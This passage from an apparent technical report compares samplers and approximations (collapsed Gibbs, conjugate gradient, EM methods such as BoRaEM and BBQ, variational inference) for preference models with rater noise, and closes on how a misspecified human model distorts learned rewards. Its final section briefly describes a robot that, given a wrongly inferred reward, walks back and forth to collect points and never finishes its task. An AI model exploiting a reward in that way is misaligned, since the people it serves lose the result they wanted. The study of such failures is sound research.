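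Their proof splits the chain into the average of each group of effects and the deviations from those averages. If every user has the same number of ratings, and so does every film, these two parts evolve independently. In the plain sampler, the averages move slowly. The collapsed sampler draws them afresh in every sweep, so only the deviations can slow it down. If each user has also rated each film equally often, even the deviations cause no delay and every sweep gives an independent draw. For the plain sampler, the mixing time in that case is

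1 + max over k of (N/I_k) · (σ_k²/σ_E²),

where I_k is the number of categories in group k, such as the number of users, and σ_k² is the variance of their effects. The group with the fewest categories therefore tends to cause the most trouble, because each of its categories has the most ratings.

Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues computed mixing times for 73,421 lecture ratings by students at ETH Zurich, with every variance set to 1. These data are unbalanced, so the theory doesn't strictly apply.

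| Effects in the model | Plain Gibbs, sweeps | Collapsed Gibbs, sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 2,972 students and 1,128 lecturers | 68.9 | 7.8 |
| 2,972 students and 14 departments | 5,245.6 | 4.8 |
| All six groups, one with only two categories | 36,687 | 137 |

The formula works well anyway. Fourteen departments average 5,244 ratings each, so the formula predicts a mixing time of 5,245 for the second row. A preference model could have the same problem if it included an effect for whether someone rated films on a phone or a computer.

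In another test, the sampler also estimated the variances, for five of the six groups. A thousand sweeps took 13.2 seconds with plain Gibbs and 14.2 seconds with collapsed Gibbs. At the measured rates, 100 effective draws of μ would take 24 minutes with plain Gibbs, 15 minutes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run in the statistical program Stan, and 1.5 seconds with collapsed Gibbs. Collapsing sped up sampling of the variances less. The collapsed sampler was slowest for the spread of the department effects, where 100 effective draws would take 40 seconds.

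### Separate communities and yes-or-no answers

Even the collapsed sampler can be slow if the ratings connect users poorly. Suppose users and films form two communities, and nobody rates a film from the other community. Raising the generosity of all users in one community and lowering the appeal of all its films by the same amount then changes no predicted rating, but it affects how those films rank against the other community's. The ratings contain no direct evidence about how the two sets of films compare, so the posterior is wide in this direction and the sampler moves along it slowly.

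Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues express this in a bound on the collapsed sampler's total cost. With N ratings and p effects, the cost is of order

(N + p) · min(n̄, T_aux),

where n̄ is the average number of ratings per user or film. T_aux is the mixing time of a random walk that goes from a user to a film she rated, then to another user who rated that film, and so on. With two separate communities the walk never crosses over, so T_aux is infinite and the cost per rating grows with n̄. When the ratings link users to films at random, T_aux is small. A formula for such data, which assumes that all users have equally many ratings and so do all films, puts it at no more than about 1.3 if each has at least 50. Asking some users about the other community's films would both speed up the sampler and provide the missing evidence.

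The bound assumes two groups, balanced data, normal errors and known variances. With yes-or-no answers, the sampler can't average over the users' effects exactly, so Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues use local centring, which temporarily replaces each user's effect a_i with ξ_i = μ + a_i. The sampler draws μ given the ξ_i, updates each ξ_i by Metropolis-Hastings and converts back. For normal errors, they prove that this increases the mixing time by no more than a constant. They also simulated yes-or-no answers from a logistic model with unknown variances, where each user had rated about a tenth of the films. The mixing time did not grow with the number of answers, though the variances mixed roughly half as fast as with numerical ratings.

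### Drawing all the effects at once

A sampler could also avoid alternating between users and films by drawing all their effects in one block. This requires solving equations with a matrix Q that has one row per user and one per film. Most of its entries are zero, because each user rates only a small share of the films. *Conjugate gradient methods for high-dimensional GLMMs* (Pandolfi, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella, 2024) shows that the standard method, Cholesky factorisation, fills in most of these zeros as it works, so its running time still grows like p³.

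A conjugate gradient sampler instead draws a random vector z with covariance Q and solves Qθ = m + z, where m depends on the data and the prior. The exact solution θ would be a correct draw of all the effects, but the conjugate gradient method finds an approximate one by repeatedly multiplying a vector by Q, which takes little computation when most entries of Q are zero. On 25 million MovieLens ratings, with 221,589 unknown effects, it needed 27 iterations and 1.4 × 10⁹ operations. Cholesky factorisation would have needed 3,140 times as many operations.

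The method also works for logistic answers, because Pólya-Gamma variables turn them into normal measurements. But it works less well when a model contains many overlapping categories. Pandolfi and colleagues modelled how 70,000 Americans voted, using categories such as age, income and state. Adding an effect for every pair of categories raised the number of iterations from 36 to 343, and Cholesky factorisation then needed about a fifth as much computation as the method did.

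Drawing the effects in one block doesn't remove their dependence on the hidden variables. For a user who answers the same question very many times, with a utility gap of ψ and a probability p of picking the better option, the mixing time of the Pólya-Gamma sampler is about

tanh(ψ/2) / (2ψ · p(1 − p)).

The numerator divided by 2ψ is the precision the sampler assigns to each answer once it has fixed the hidden variable, and p(1 − p) is the information the answer actually provides. The mixing time is about two sweeps at a gap of 2 and about 34 at a gap of 6. The easy questions that help a learner detect lapses can therefore slow the sampling of weights if no harder questions provide information about the same weights.

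Ascolani and Zanella (2025), in *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression*, prove mixing-time bounds for the normal link function, where the hidden variables are perceived utilities. As the numbers of answers and weights both grow, the mixing time stays bounded in some settings and increases without limit in others. The bounds depend on the features and the prior, and the paper uses them to recommend priors that guarantee fast mixing.

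### Pairs of chains that meet

Ceriani, Pandolfi and Zanella (2024), in *Linear-cost unbiased posterior estimates for crossed effects and matrix factorization models*, found a way to spread even the burn-in over many machines. They run two chains, X and Y, with X one sweep ahead. Both follow the usual Gibbs rules, but they share random numbers in a way that brings them together. They meet at some sweep T and are identical from then on. To estimate the posterior mean of a quantity h, the method computes

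h(X_k) + ∑ [h(X_t) − h(Y_t)], with t running from k + 1 to T − 1.

Y is one sweep behind, so Y_t has the same distribution as X_{t−1}, and each term in the sum adds, on average, the change that one more sweep would make. Together, the terms account for all the sweeps after the k-th, so the estimate has no bias from the starting point. A thousand machines can each run one short pair of chains, and the average of their estimates is also unbiased. This takes more total computation than one long chain, but less time.

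For normal errors with known variances, Ceriani and colleagues prove that the average meeting time exceeds the mixing time by at most a logarithmic factor. On the Zurich ratings with only students and lecturers, chains met after an average of 6.9 sweeps with the collapsed sampler and 22.8 with plain Gibbs. With five groups, the averages rose to 9.3 and 68.3.

They also tried matrix factorisation, which applies the factor models above to ratings. In simulations with up to 1,000 users and 1,000 films, the coupled chains met after about ten sweeps when the sampler used local centring. With the plain sampler, meeting times grew very quickly with the size of the data.

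These simulations used only one factor. With two or more, rotating the users' weights and the films' scores together doesn't change any prediction, so the posterior contains many equivalent solutions and the chains may take much longer to meet. The ten-factor models in the earlier section would have this problem.

### Noise that differs by user

The proofs about crossed users and films all assume numerical ratings, normal errors and known variances. The experiments by Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues and by Pandolfi and colleagues also include yes-or-no answers, and those by Ceriani and colleagues include ratings with heavier-tailed errors. But these models all use the same noise level for every user, so none of the results covers a separate lapse rate or β for each person.

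A simple calculation suggests that lapse rates needn't slow the chain much. Suppose a user has answered n questions, all near-ties, so that her answers say nothing about whether she was paying attention. With the Beta(10, 2) prior and her weights held fixed, the mixing time of her lapse rate is exactly

1 + n/12,

where 12 is the sum of the two prior parameters. This is about five sweeps for 50 answers. For 5,000 answers it would be about 418, but easier questions would shorten it by providing real evidence about her attention. The calculation ignores the ridge between weights and lapses, which could add further delay.

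Giving each user a separate β causes more trouble if all users share one set of utilities. With 50 million answers, the scale ridge is so narrow that the sampler barely moves along it. An analyst who wants to interpret the βs therefore needs one of the remedies described earlier.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces a short list of weights with a utility for every item, so its matrices are larger. With m items, exact sampling has to factorise an m × m matrix, which takes about m³ operations and storage for m² numbers. A Pólya-Gamma sampler has to repeat this factorisation in every sweep because its hidden variables change the matrix.

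If each of the million users has her own Gaussian process, the sampler can work with just the 50 utility differences she was asked about. That takes about 50³ = 125,000 operations per user, four or five times as many as the model with 20 features needs. Gaussian processes shared across users need far more computation. A consensus utility function over 10,000 items needs 10¹² operations per sweep and an 800 MB matrix. For 5,000 users and 100 items, modeling all 500,000 utilities as one exact Gaussian process would need about 10¹⁷ operations per sweep and a 2 TB matrix.

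Elliptical slice sampling avoids some of this work because it only needs draws from the prior. It can factorise the prior covariance once and then make each proposal with about m² operations. But if the learner also has to estimate how smooth the utilities are, every new smoothness value requires another factorisation.

### Reading only part of the data

Stochastic-gradient MCMC shortens each step by estimating the gradient of the log posterior from a random batch of answers. The simplest version, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, updates the unknowns by

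θ ← θ + (h/2)·ĝ + √h·ξ,

where ĝ is the estimated gradient, h is the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. There is no accept-or-reject step, because checking a proposal would require reading all the answers.

Without that check, the draws are biased. Take a single parameter whose true posterior is normal with variance v, and let each step read m of the N answers. For small steps, the variance of the draws is approximately

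v · (1 + hN/(4mv)).

The extra term comes from the randomness of the batches and makes the sampler overstate the uncertainty. A smaller h reduces this bias but slows the chain, whose mixing time is 2v/h steps. Keeping the excess variance at 10% requires h = 0.4·v·m/N, which gives a mixing time of 5N/m steps. Each step reads m answers, so the chain reads 5N answers per mixing time, equivalent to five passes through the full dataset, whatever the batch size. For this parameter, small batches don't reduce computation compared with a Gibbs sampler that mixes in five sweeps. Better gradient estimates, such as ones that correct each batch using a full gradient computed earlier, can reduce the computation needed.

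Langevin steps can be badly biased even when they use all the data. In Gao and Owen's simulation with 1,000 users and 1,000 films, the Langevin sampler's median estimate of the noise variance was 65, but the true value was 1. Adding an accept-or-reject step lowered the estimate to 2.7, but the chain then mixed even more slowly than plain Gibbs. Gao and Owen also noted that samplers that read only part of the data had been designed for independent observations. Crossed data aren't independent, because two ratings of the same film are related.

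### Large neural reward models

The reward models that developers use to train language models can have billions of weights. Suppose one has 7 billion, and the data consist of 100,000 comparisons, each between two replies of 500 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A common rule of thumb is that computing a gradient takes six operations per weight per token, so one full gradient takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 100 gradients per draw would need about 4 × 10²³ operations for 1,000 draws. By the same rule, training a language model of this size on 2 trillion tokens takes about a fifth as many.

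Those draws would fill 14 TB at two bytes per weight, and scoring a new reply with all of them would mean running 1,000 networks. The chain's convergence would also be hard to check, because the posterior of a neural network has a vast number of equivalent peaks. For example, renumbering the units in a layer leaves every prediction unchanged.

It takes less computation to train the network in the usual way, freeze it and sample only the last layer. The reward is then a weighted sum of the network's final outputs, so these outputs are the features of an ordinary logistic model. With 4,096 of them, one sweep over the 100,000 comparisons takes about 1.7 × 10¹² operations. Five thousand sweeps would take less than 1% of the operations needed for one full gradient of the whole network, though the network has to process every reply once beforehand. Scoring a new reply with 1,000 draws takes only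 one pass through the network.

This approach ignores uncertainty about the features. If the frozen network produces the same outputs for two replies, every draw will give them the same reward, even if people would clearly prefer one. The draws may also agree closely about an unusual reply because the network's outputs for it resemble those for familiar replies.

Noise estimates are especially at risk because a large network can memorise wrong answers during training, and its features may then make those answers look correct. A sampler that fits the last layer to the same comparisons would find few contradictions and underestimate the lapse rate. Fitting the last layer to comparisons that weren't used to train the network avoids this.

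Giving each user a separate last layer is infeasible because the matrix work alone would take about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations per user per sweep. Personalised models such as PReF avoid this by reducing the network's output to a few shared scores.

### Measured run times

Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues timed their sampler on data from a survey taken before Spain's November 2019 general election. The model used seven characteristics, such as province, age and previous vote, to predict which of three parties each of 9,234 respondents would choose. It had 210 regression parameters and unknown covariances. On a consumer computer, one sweep of their sampler took 0.08 seconds, while one iteration of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Stan took 4.46 seconds because it needed an average of 334 gradient steps. At the measured rates, 100 effective draws of the slowest-mixing coefficient would take about one minute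 with their sampler and 24 minutes with Stan.

The example with a million users has about 5,400 times as many answers as this survey. If the time per answer stayed the same, a sweep would take seven minutes and 5,000 sweeps would take 25 days. That is much longer than the estimate from operation counts, partly because the survey model is different and partly because its sampler was written in Python, which is slow for this kind of work. The same run would take about six hours if it were divided evenly between 100 such computers. If the mixing time were 400 sweeps instead of 10, that run would produce only about six independent draws.

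## Faster estimates in place of sampling

A sampler produces thousands of complete estimates of the unknowns, but a system that only ranks options needs just one good estimate. Expectation-maximization (EM) finds one by alternating between two steps. The E-step averages over hidden variables, such as whether each answer was a guess, using the current estimates of the other unknowns. The M-step treats those averages as data and re-estimates the other unknowns. Dawid and Skene fitted their confusion matrices this way in 1979, with the correct category of each question as the hidden variable.

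A round of EM never makes the estimates less probable, and the analyst has no step size to tune. But the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, where the estimates are more probable than any nearby but less probable than others farther away.

Two EM algorithms from 2026 estimate preferences and noise together. Both resemble the Gibbs samplers above, with averages in place of the random draws.

### EM for rewards and rationality

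Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, estimates one reward r for each item and one β for each worker. Its hidden variables are the Pólya-Gamma ωs. For each answer, let d be the current reward of the item the worker picked minus that of the item she rejected.

1. For every answer, compute the mean of ω, which is κ = tanh(βd/2) / (2βd), or ¼ if βd = 0.
2. For every worker, set β = ½∑d / (∑κd² + 1/σ²), where the sums run over her answers and σ is the standard deviation of the normal prior on β.
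3. Solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. They make each item's reward a weighted average over its comparisons. A comparison contributes the opponent's reward plus 1/(2βκ) if the item won, or minus 1/(2βκ) if it lost, with weight β²κ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, put the rewards back on a standard scale, and return to step 1.

The algorithm stops when a round improves the average log-likelihood by less than one millionth. In step 3, a spammer with β = 0 has no weight, and a worker with β = 0.5 has about a quarter of the weight of one with β = 1. An adversary with β = −1 has the same weight as a worker with β = 1, but the algorithm reverses her answers.

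Suppose a worker's current β is 0.8. In three comparisons, she picked items that were better by 1, better by 2 and worse by 1, which give κ values of 0.237, 0.208 and 0.237. Without the prior, step 2 would set her β to 0.77. With the prior at its default of σ = 1, it sets her β to 0.43. The prior pulls β towards zero, the value for a spammer, when a worker has given few answers.

Steps 2 and 3 can get stuck at a local optimum because each depends on the result of the other. To show that this does little harm, Shejole and colleagues arrange the products of β and r in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. Every row is a multiple of the same list of rewards, so the table is a rank-one matrix. Each answer measures the difference between two entries in one row, and the M-step searches for the rank-one matrix that best fits these measurements. Mathematicians have proved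 that, under certain conditions, every local optimum of such a problem is close to the global one. The distance between them depends on how well the best rank-one matrix fits the measurements.

The theorem holds only under severe conditions. All rewards must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a worker with β = 1 would pick the better of two items at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must be at least some multiple of the number of workers times the number of items, and the constants in the proof put that multiple in the millions. The proof also assumes that no worker's comparisons form a cycle, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. But a worker who avoids cycles can compare at most K − 1 different pairs of K items, so the last two conditions can hardly both hold. The theorem also covers only a single M-step. Shejole and colleagues show only that the full algorithm approaches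 a stationary point of the likelihood, so the case for using it depends on how it performs in tests.

### Clean crowds and dirty crowds

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two real datasets. In the first, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. In the second, 624 workers made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation with the true order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

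| Method | Faces: correlation | Faces: seconds | Reading: correlation | Reading: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 0.9 | 0.341 | 1.4 |
| FactorBT | 0.5785 | 169 | 0.368 | 101 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | 138 | 0.378 | 84 |
| BoRaEM's model with gradient descent | 0.5793 | 83 | 0.369 | 78 |
| BoRaEM | 0.5795 | 6.6 | 0.370 | 8.3 |

On the face dataset, modelling the workers made little difference: BoRaEM put 79.2% of pairs in the right order and plain Bradley-Terry 79.0%. The dataset's creators had already removed spammers, so the remaining workers probably differed little in reliability. BoRaEM's advantage over the other noise models was speed. Gradient descent on the same model gave almost the same ranking but took about thirteen times as long.

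On the reading data, Crowd-BT did best, ordering 70.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.6% for BoRaEM and 68.0% for plain Bradley-Terry. The ranking of the noise models may not be stable, because Bugakova and colleagues found FactorBT more accurate than Crowd-BT on a slightly larger version of the same data.

The differences became large when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44% of all workers. Some spammers clicked at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. BoRaEM and the gradient-descent methods with a β for each worker held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. Plain Bradley-Terry became much less accurate.

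This pattern arises because, when two items are nearly tied, plain Bradley-Terry in effect gives every worker's vote equal weight, while the best possible method weights each vote by the worker's β. Equal weighting keeps a fraction (mean of β)² / (mean of β²) of the information that the best weights would extract.

| Crowd | Information kept by counting votes |
|---|---|
| β varies around 1 with standard deviation 0.2 | 96% |
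| β spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 75% |
| 44% random clickers, the rest with β = 1 | 56% |
| 44% adversaries with β = −1, the rest with β = 1 | 1.2% |
| β spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0% |

When workers are careful, even knowing every β perfectly would reduce the number of answers needed by only 4%. When 44% of workers are adversaries, a vote count needs 81 times as many answers as the best method. When β is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the honest workers and the adversaries cancel out, so more votes don't help. Shejole and colleagues simulated such a crowd and found that plain Bradley-Terry performed poorly no matter how many comparisons it had.

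The learner has to estimate every β, though, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of weighting. Shejole and colleagues also simulated 500 workers with β between 0 and 1. With 2,000 comparisons, or four per worker, plain Bradley-Terry gave a better ranking than BoRaEM or Crowd-BT.

Modelling noise also helps less when the model describes the wrong kind of noise. Bugakova and colleagues asked workers to compare Google's first page of search results with the fifth page from Yandex, a Russian search engine. They then added spammers who always clicked on the left, until there were as many spammers as real workers. FactorBT and plain Bradley-Terry rated Google's page higher at every level of spam, but Crowd-BT, which has no parameter for side preference, didn't. In a second test, Google received an altered query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should have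 won. Half of the added spammers always chose the left and half always chose Yandex. Only FactorBT and Crowd-BT gave the right result, and Bugakova and colleagues could not explain why Crowd-BT was the more stable of the two.

### EM for item scores and lapse rates

Aczel and colleagues call their algorithm BBQ, for Bayesian Bradley-Terry with rater quality. It gives each item a positive score λ, the exponential of its utility, and each rater a quality q, which is one minus her lapse rate. The hidden variables are whether the rater was paying attention and the finishing times in Caron and Doucet's race. Each round has three steps:

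1. Weight every answer by the probability that the rater was paying attention, γ = qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2), with p as in step 1 of the Gibbs sweep.
2. For every rater with n answers, set q = (∑γ + 9) / (n + 10).
3. For every item, set λ = (∑γ over its wins + 4) / (T + 0.1). Here T adds up γ / (λ + λ′) over all its comparisons, with λ′ the opponent's score and both scores taken from the previous round.

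The constants come from a Beta(10, 2) prior on quality and a Gamma prior on the scores with shape 5 and rate 0.1. T is the average of the hidden times that a Gibbs sampler would draw.

The second step adds up the weights of Farid's five answers about films: 0.85 + 0.88 + 0.88 + 0.68 + 0.13 = 3.42. The new q is therefore 12.42/15 = 0.83, a lapse rate of 17%. The Gibbs sampler drew its labels and lapse rate at random, but EM counts the last answer as 13% attentive and keeps only one lapse rate.

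Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ by resampling the raters in each dataset thousands of times and checking how often each method found the best item. One dataset compares 28 image-compression models, with an official leaderboard as the reference. Only some of its raters had passed tests of their eyesight and their screens. HUMAINE, the largest dataset, contains 105,220 comparisons of language models.

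| Dataset | Bradley-Terry without rater quality | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| Image compression, all raters | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| HUMAINE | 97.4% | 82.7% | 98.5% |

Noise modelling again helped mainly when the crowd was unreliable. Ignoring rater quality lowered performance by one percentage point with screened raters and by almost 38 points with unscreened raters.

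When all raters took part, the three methods' complete rankings agreed with the leaderboard almost equally well, with correlations of about 0.921. The advantage was in finding the single best model, and a stronger prior on the scores could also achieve this. When Aczel and colleagues raised the shape of the Gamma prior from 5 to 100, Bradley-Terry without rater quality found the best compression model in at least 99.5% of resamples, though its correlation with the leaderboard fell slightly, from about 0.924 to 0.905. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, which sells ranking services based on such models and paid for the image-compression study.

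BBQ took a few seconds on every dataset, while Crowd-BT took about 15 minutes on HUMAINE, although its code was more heavily optimised.

Aczel and colleagues also checked whether the methods' uncertainty estimates were realistic. They simulated two equally good items, with 50 coin-flip answers from each rater, and calculated a 99% interval for each score. Intervals that didn't overlap counted as a false difference. This happened slightly less than 1% of the time for BBQ and Crowd-BT, and about 0.1% of the time for Bradley-Terry without rater quality. They took 1% as the correct rate, which holds if one score is always too high by as much as the other is too low. If the errors were independent, accurate 99% intervals would fail to overlap only about 0.03% of the time, and BBQ's intervals would be too narrow. The test also provides little evidence about mixed crowds, because every simulated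 answer was a coin flip.

### A normal curve around the best estimate

Crowd-BT has no posterior, so its intervals came from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best estimate. The Laplace approximation is the Bayesian version of this method. It finds the peak of the posterior and replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred there. The covariance matrix is the inverse of −H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log posterior at the peak, so a sharper peak gives a narrower distribution.

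With Farid's weight on action films at 2 and his lapse rate at 20%, the posterior for his weight on film length peaks at +0.28. A single best estimate would imply that he likes longer films. The Laplace approximation adds a standard deviation of 0.95, which gives a 62% chance that he does. The exact posterior gives 53%, because it is lopsided, with more probability below zero than the normal curve has. The approximation is slightly wrong, but it includes the uncertainty that a single estimate leaves out.

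The Laplace method is less reliable when the lapse rate is close to zero, because the normal curve would extend to negative rates. It also describes only one peak, so it would miss the reversed ranking that exists whenever β can be negative. For large models, inverting the matrix requires a lot of computation. Simpson and Gurevych note that in Gaussian-process models, the computation for the standard Laplace method grows with the cube of the number of data points.

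### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as normal ones, and searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln q(θ) − ln p(θ | D) over draws from q. Computing it requires the constant Z, so the algorithm instead maximises the evidence lower bound:

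ELBO(q) = E_q[ln p(D, θ)] − E_q[ln q(θ)] = ln Z − divergence.

Since ln Z doesn't depend on q, raising the bound by some amount lowers the divergence by the same amount. The first expression doesn't contain Z, so the algorithm never has to compute Z.

The most common family assumes that blocks of unknowns are independent of each other. This is the mean-field assumption. The algorithm updates one block at a time:

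ln q(block) = average of ln p(D, θ) over the other blocks + constant.

The procedure resembles a Gibbs sweep, except that each block depends on the average behaviour of the others instead of their latest draws. *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial Logit Models* (Bansal, Krueger and colleagues, 2019) lists the practical advantages over MCMC: the computer doesn't have to store thousands of draws, and the analyst can see when the algorithm has converged.

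The independence assumption makes the result too confident when two unknowns depend strongly on each other. In the earlier example of one repeated question, about 950 answers determined βd to be 2, give or take 5%, but β itself could still be anywhere from 0.35 to 5.7. A mean-field approximation for log β and log d gives a 95% range for β of 1.28 to 1.56. This range for the rationality parameter is much narrower than the data justify, because the approximation holds d at its average when calculating the spread of β. The error for the product βd is 7% instead of 5%, so predictions stay reasonable even though the estimate of noise is badly overconfident. A Laplace approximation on the same log scale avoids the problem because its covariance matrix accounts for β falling as d rises.

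Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, met a similar problem in a model where tastes vary between people and from one choice to the next. Their first approximation treated a person's average taste as independent of her taste on each occasion, and it severely underestimated how much people differ. They solved this without changing the model. They wrote her taste on each occasion as her average plus a deviation and treated those two as independent, which ignored a weaker dependence than before.

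### How the approximations compare with MCMC

In simulations with that corrected version, Krueger and colleagues found that variational inference was 2.8 to 17.7 times as fast as MCMC and maximum simulated likelihood, a non-Bayesian method, with comparable or better accuracy. Bansal and colleagues ran similar simulations in which each person's tastes stayed the same, and their fastest accurate method was up to 16 times as fast as either of those two methods.

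Their results also show that accuracy depends on the choice of approximation. The logistic model requires an average that has no exact formula, and researchers approximate it in several ways. Most of the variational methods recovered the true parameters and predicted choices as well as MCMC did, but those that replaced the average with a cruder bound, a modified form of Jensen's inequality, did worse.

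The speed comparisons probably overstate the advantage of variational inference somewhat. The MCMC methods in both studies updated the parameters for people's tastes with random-walk Metropolis steps, which need tuning and explore slowly. Neither study tested a Pólya-Gamma or collapsed Gibbs sampler. However, Bansal and colleagues found Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in Stan too slow to include. They cite one comparison in which the Metropolis method took 12 minutes and Stan had to run overnight.

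For the normal link function, *Fast variational Bayes methods for multinomial probit models* (2022) avoids one of the harmful independence assumptions. Its approximation uses the exact distribution of the hidden perceived utilities given the other unknowns, which preserves the dependence between utilities and weights. On data on laundry detergent purchases, the resulting densities were close to those from MCMC and took a small fraction of the time to compute. Using only part of the data at each step made the method even faster and hardly affected its predictions.

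Random batches work better with variational inference than with MCMC. In MCMC, the noise from the batches makes the draws too spread out. Variational inference uses an optimiser, which can shrink its steps as it goes so that the noise averages out. Simpson and Gurevych use variational inference with random batches for their model of thousands of users, and the time and memory each step needs don't depend on the size of the dataset.

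These comparisons are good evidence that variational inference can estimate tastes quickly. None of them estimated a separate noise level for each user, so they don't show that it can measure how reliable each user is, and the calculation for β and d gives a reason to doubt that it can.

### When the lost uncertainty matters

A single estimate is usually enough when there are many answers and the goal is to find the overall order of the items. In the face data, for instance, a distribution around each score would add little to the ranking. Average predictions for a population also tend to stay accurate with a single estimate, since errors about individuals partly cancel.

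A system that acts on a few answers from one person needs more than a point estimate. If it has only a best guess of +0.28 for Farid's weight on length, it will recommend long films as confidently as if he had answered five hundred questions. The full posterior would show even odds on whether he prefers long films, which is a reason to ask him again.

Choosing that question also requires a measure of uncertainty. Expected information gain compares the predictions of different samples, so with only one estimate, every question scores zero. Wang and colleagues therefore fit a variational distribution after each answer. They estimate the gradient of the bound from random draws. This estimate was very unstable at first, but writing each draw as a smooth function of standard normal noise cut its median variance from 7.35 to 0.02 on one dataset.

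They compared the variational method with one that treats every answer as a strict constraint, using simulated answers to problems based on eight real datasets. When all the answers were correct, the strict method supported the true order of the options slightly better on seven of the eight datasets. When 30% were wrong, the variational method did better on all eight. On the first dataset, it scored 0.856 and the strict method scored 0.799, where a perfect score is 1.

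An approximation that is too narrow can still distort the choice of questions. If it left almost no uncertainty about Grace's lapse rate, easy questions that could show the estimate was wrong would seem less useful than they are.

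## What goes wrong when the noise model is wrong

The methods so far assume a form for the errors, such as a logistic curve with lapses, and estimate only its parameters. If the form is wrong, more answers can make the learner more certain without making it more accurate. Assuming as little as possible about the errors and estimating their form from the data can only partly solve this problem.

### Behaviour alone does not reveal goals

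*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and errors. The learner sees only the behaviour, p(R), but the paper assumes the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

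If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, the process that turns Alice's wishes into choices, then every reward function fits her behaviour. Suppose Alice always chooses 19 °C over 15 °C. She may want 19 °C and act on her wishes, want 15 °C and always do the opposite of what she wants, or want nothing in particular and have a planner that picks 19 °C whatever the reward. Because a planner can ignore the reward function, some planner matches any reward function to any behaviour. The learner can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any behaviour could have under any reward function.

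Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help when several fit equally well. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits Alice, a few extra lines of code can compute her behaviour and output a planner that always produces it, together with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore almost as simple as the simplest one. Another empty explanation gives Alice a reward of 1 for whatever she does, which makes her perfectly rational. It also takes very little code to reverse the sign of a reward and have the planner reverse it back, so "Alice likes 19 °C" is about as simple as "Alice dislikes 19 °C and acts against her wishes". This is a general version of the sign problem for β.

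The argument works only in a programming language where these operations are short. Ordinary languages qualify, though someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. To show that simplicity favours the empty explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the true explanation is more complex than the behaviour itself, which they argue for but don't prove. A full account of someone's biases would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The result about reversed signs is better supported because it doesn't depend on this claim.

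Neither result applies to a learner that makes assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope that a few modest ones will be enough. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The models in this report also make such assumptions. A logistic curve with a positive β rules out both odd explanations of Alice's behaviour, because she would choose 19 °C less than half the time if she disliked it, and half the time if she wanted nothing. In practice, the important question is how accurate such an assumption has to be.

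### From a wrong model to a wrong reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed model are harmless. Let f be the assumed rule that turns rewards into behaviour and g the rule the person actually follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The error is harmless if R′ always ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as R. Provided that f works when it is correct, they prove that this happens exactly when

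g(R) = f(t(R)),

where t is a change to the reward that preserves the ranking. In other words, the real person must behave like someone who fits the model but has a harmlessly altered reward. Assuming the wrong positive β is therefore harmless, because it only rescales the rewards, but a learner that overlooks a negative β gets the ranking backwards. The definition also requires that some reward could have produced the behaviour under the assumed model. Lapses break this requirement under a plain logistic curve, because they produce log-odds that don't add up.

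An error in the model can also be harmless in one version of a problem and ruinous in another. AI researchers usually assume that people who compare two clips of a robot's behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with lower regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible behaviour. Consider a robot that loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Any two clips of two steps each have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, even if the robot walks towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Under the regret model, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0, while a step away has a regret of 2, because the robot loses one point for that step and another for the step back.

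Suppose people follow the regret model but the learner assumes they compare total rewards. The learner can explain their answers with a reward of x for each step towards the goal and x − 2 for each step away, and any value of x fits because the clips have equal lengths. With x = 0, this is a harmless change to the true reward and the robot walks to the goal. If x is greater than 1, walking back and forth earns a positive reward of 2x − 2 per round trip, so the robot never finishes. When Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a grid-based game, the regret model predicted them better than the total-reward model did and led to better behaviour.

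Ignoring a person's biases may do more damage than the biases themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that was given a simulated person's bias with one that always modeled the person as noisily rational with β = 10. The wrong model did far more harm than any differences between the biases. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a large one. A learner that models her as seeing both will infer that the large reward is worth little more than the small one.

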